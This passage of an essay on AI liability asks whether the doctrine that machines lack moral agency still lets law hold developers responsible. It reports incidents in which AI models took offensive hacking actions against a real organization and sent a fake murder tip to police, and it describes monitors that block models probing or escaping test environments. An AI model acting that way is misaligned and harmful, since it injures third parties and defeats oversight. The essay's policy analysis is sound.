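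Anthropic ran a test of this kind after Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real organization during a security exercise. Its researchers edited the record of the episode to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. The model still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. A developer who took literally the statement that tools do nothing of themselves would not have thought to run this test, because a tool's behavior does not depend on what it is told about its situation.

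### Liability, testing and limits on development

Three beliefs about responsibility lead to different laws. The table shows what a government would probably do if it held each one.

| Belief | Liability | Testing | Limits on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every AI harm is misuse | The person with the bad purpose pays or goes to prison | Testers ask whether a system will help criminals | Developers keep dangerous systems away from bad users |
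| People answer for all AI harm, including harm nobody directed | Developers and operators also pay for carelessness and known dangers | Testers also look for actions that nobody requested | Developers also hold back systems that they can't predict or stop |
| Nobody is responsible for some AI harms | Victims need insurance or a public fund | Testing reduces the gap but can't close it | Nobody uses autonomous systems where someone must be answerable, as in war |

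The evangelical texts support the middle row much better than the top row. A Christian who denies that machines are moral agents can still hold a developer liable for a model's unexpected act, and on that view only the people involved can be held liable.

It is harder to say which people are responsible. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) finds no clear answer in existing law. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic built the model, wrote its instructions and ran the test, so nobody else could share the blame. Usually, though, one company trains a model, another builds it into a product, and a customer gives it a task. It is still true then that people are responsible, but that doesn't help a judge divide liability among them.

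Lawmakers must also choose between negligence and strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a victim has to show that the company took too little care, and most of the evidence is in the company's own logs. Strict liability removes this burden, but it gives the company a reason not to look for incidents, because it must pay for each one it finds. Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip through its own review and reported it. White House officials then said that AI companies must notify those affected by security incidents involving their models and fix the problems (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*). A duty to report weakens the incentive to stay silent, as long as someone outside the company can check compliance.

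Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a laboratory that studies AI oversight, drew a similar conclusion. Bot Mutiny quotes him as welcoming Anthropic's disclosure and saying it shows the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification". Stosz wants verifiers to examine the systems, but if every harm were misuse, they would need to examine only customers and their purposes.

Companies have begun to build safeguards on the same assumption. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that guards against the model's own behavior rather than misuse by its user. The program monitors the model for aggressive attempts to probe or escape its test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

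In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress pressed Anthropic on whether anyone had collected the network logs from its earlier cybersecurity tests and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". The members assumed that a model may do something nobody directed, but they still looked for a person to hold responsible. An evangelical could ask any AI company the same question without changing their doctrine.

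The members of Congress also noted that OpenAI had quarantined the model at the centre of its July incident and was holding back its largest planned training run while it validated its safeguards. They asked whether Anthropic would hold back comparable work. Someone who feared only misuse could let such training continue and restrict who may use the resulting model. Delaying the training makes more sense if the developer doesn't yet know why the last model misbehaved, or whether a larger one would be harder to stop.

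This resembles the duty in Exodus of an ox's owner to keep it in once he has been warned that it gores. The law doesn't forbid him to own oxen or specify how strong the fence must be, so a Christian who applied it to AI could support anything from better-isolated tests to the ban on superintelligence that religious leaders endorsed in Rome. The choice among these depends on how dangerous the next systems are likely to be, which can't be estimated from the doctrine that machines lack moral agency.
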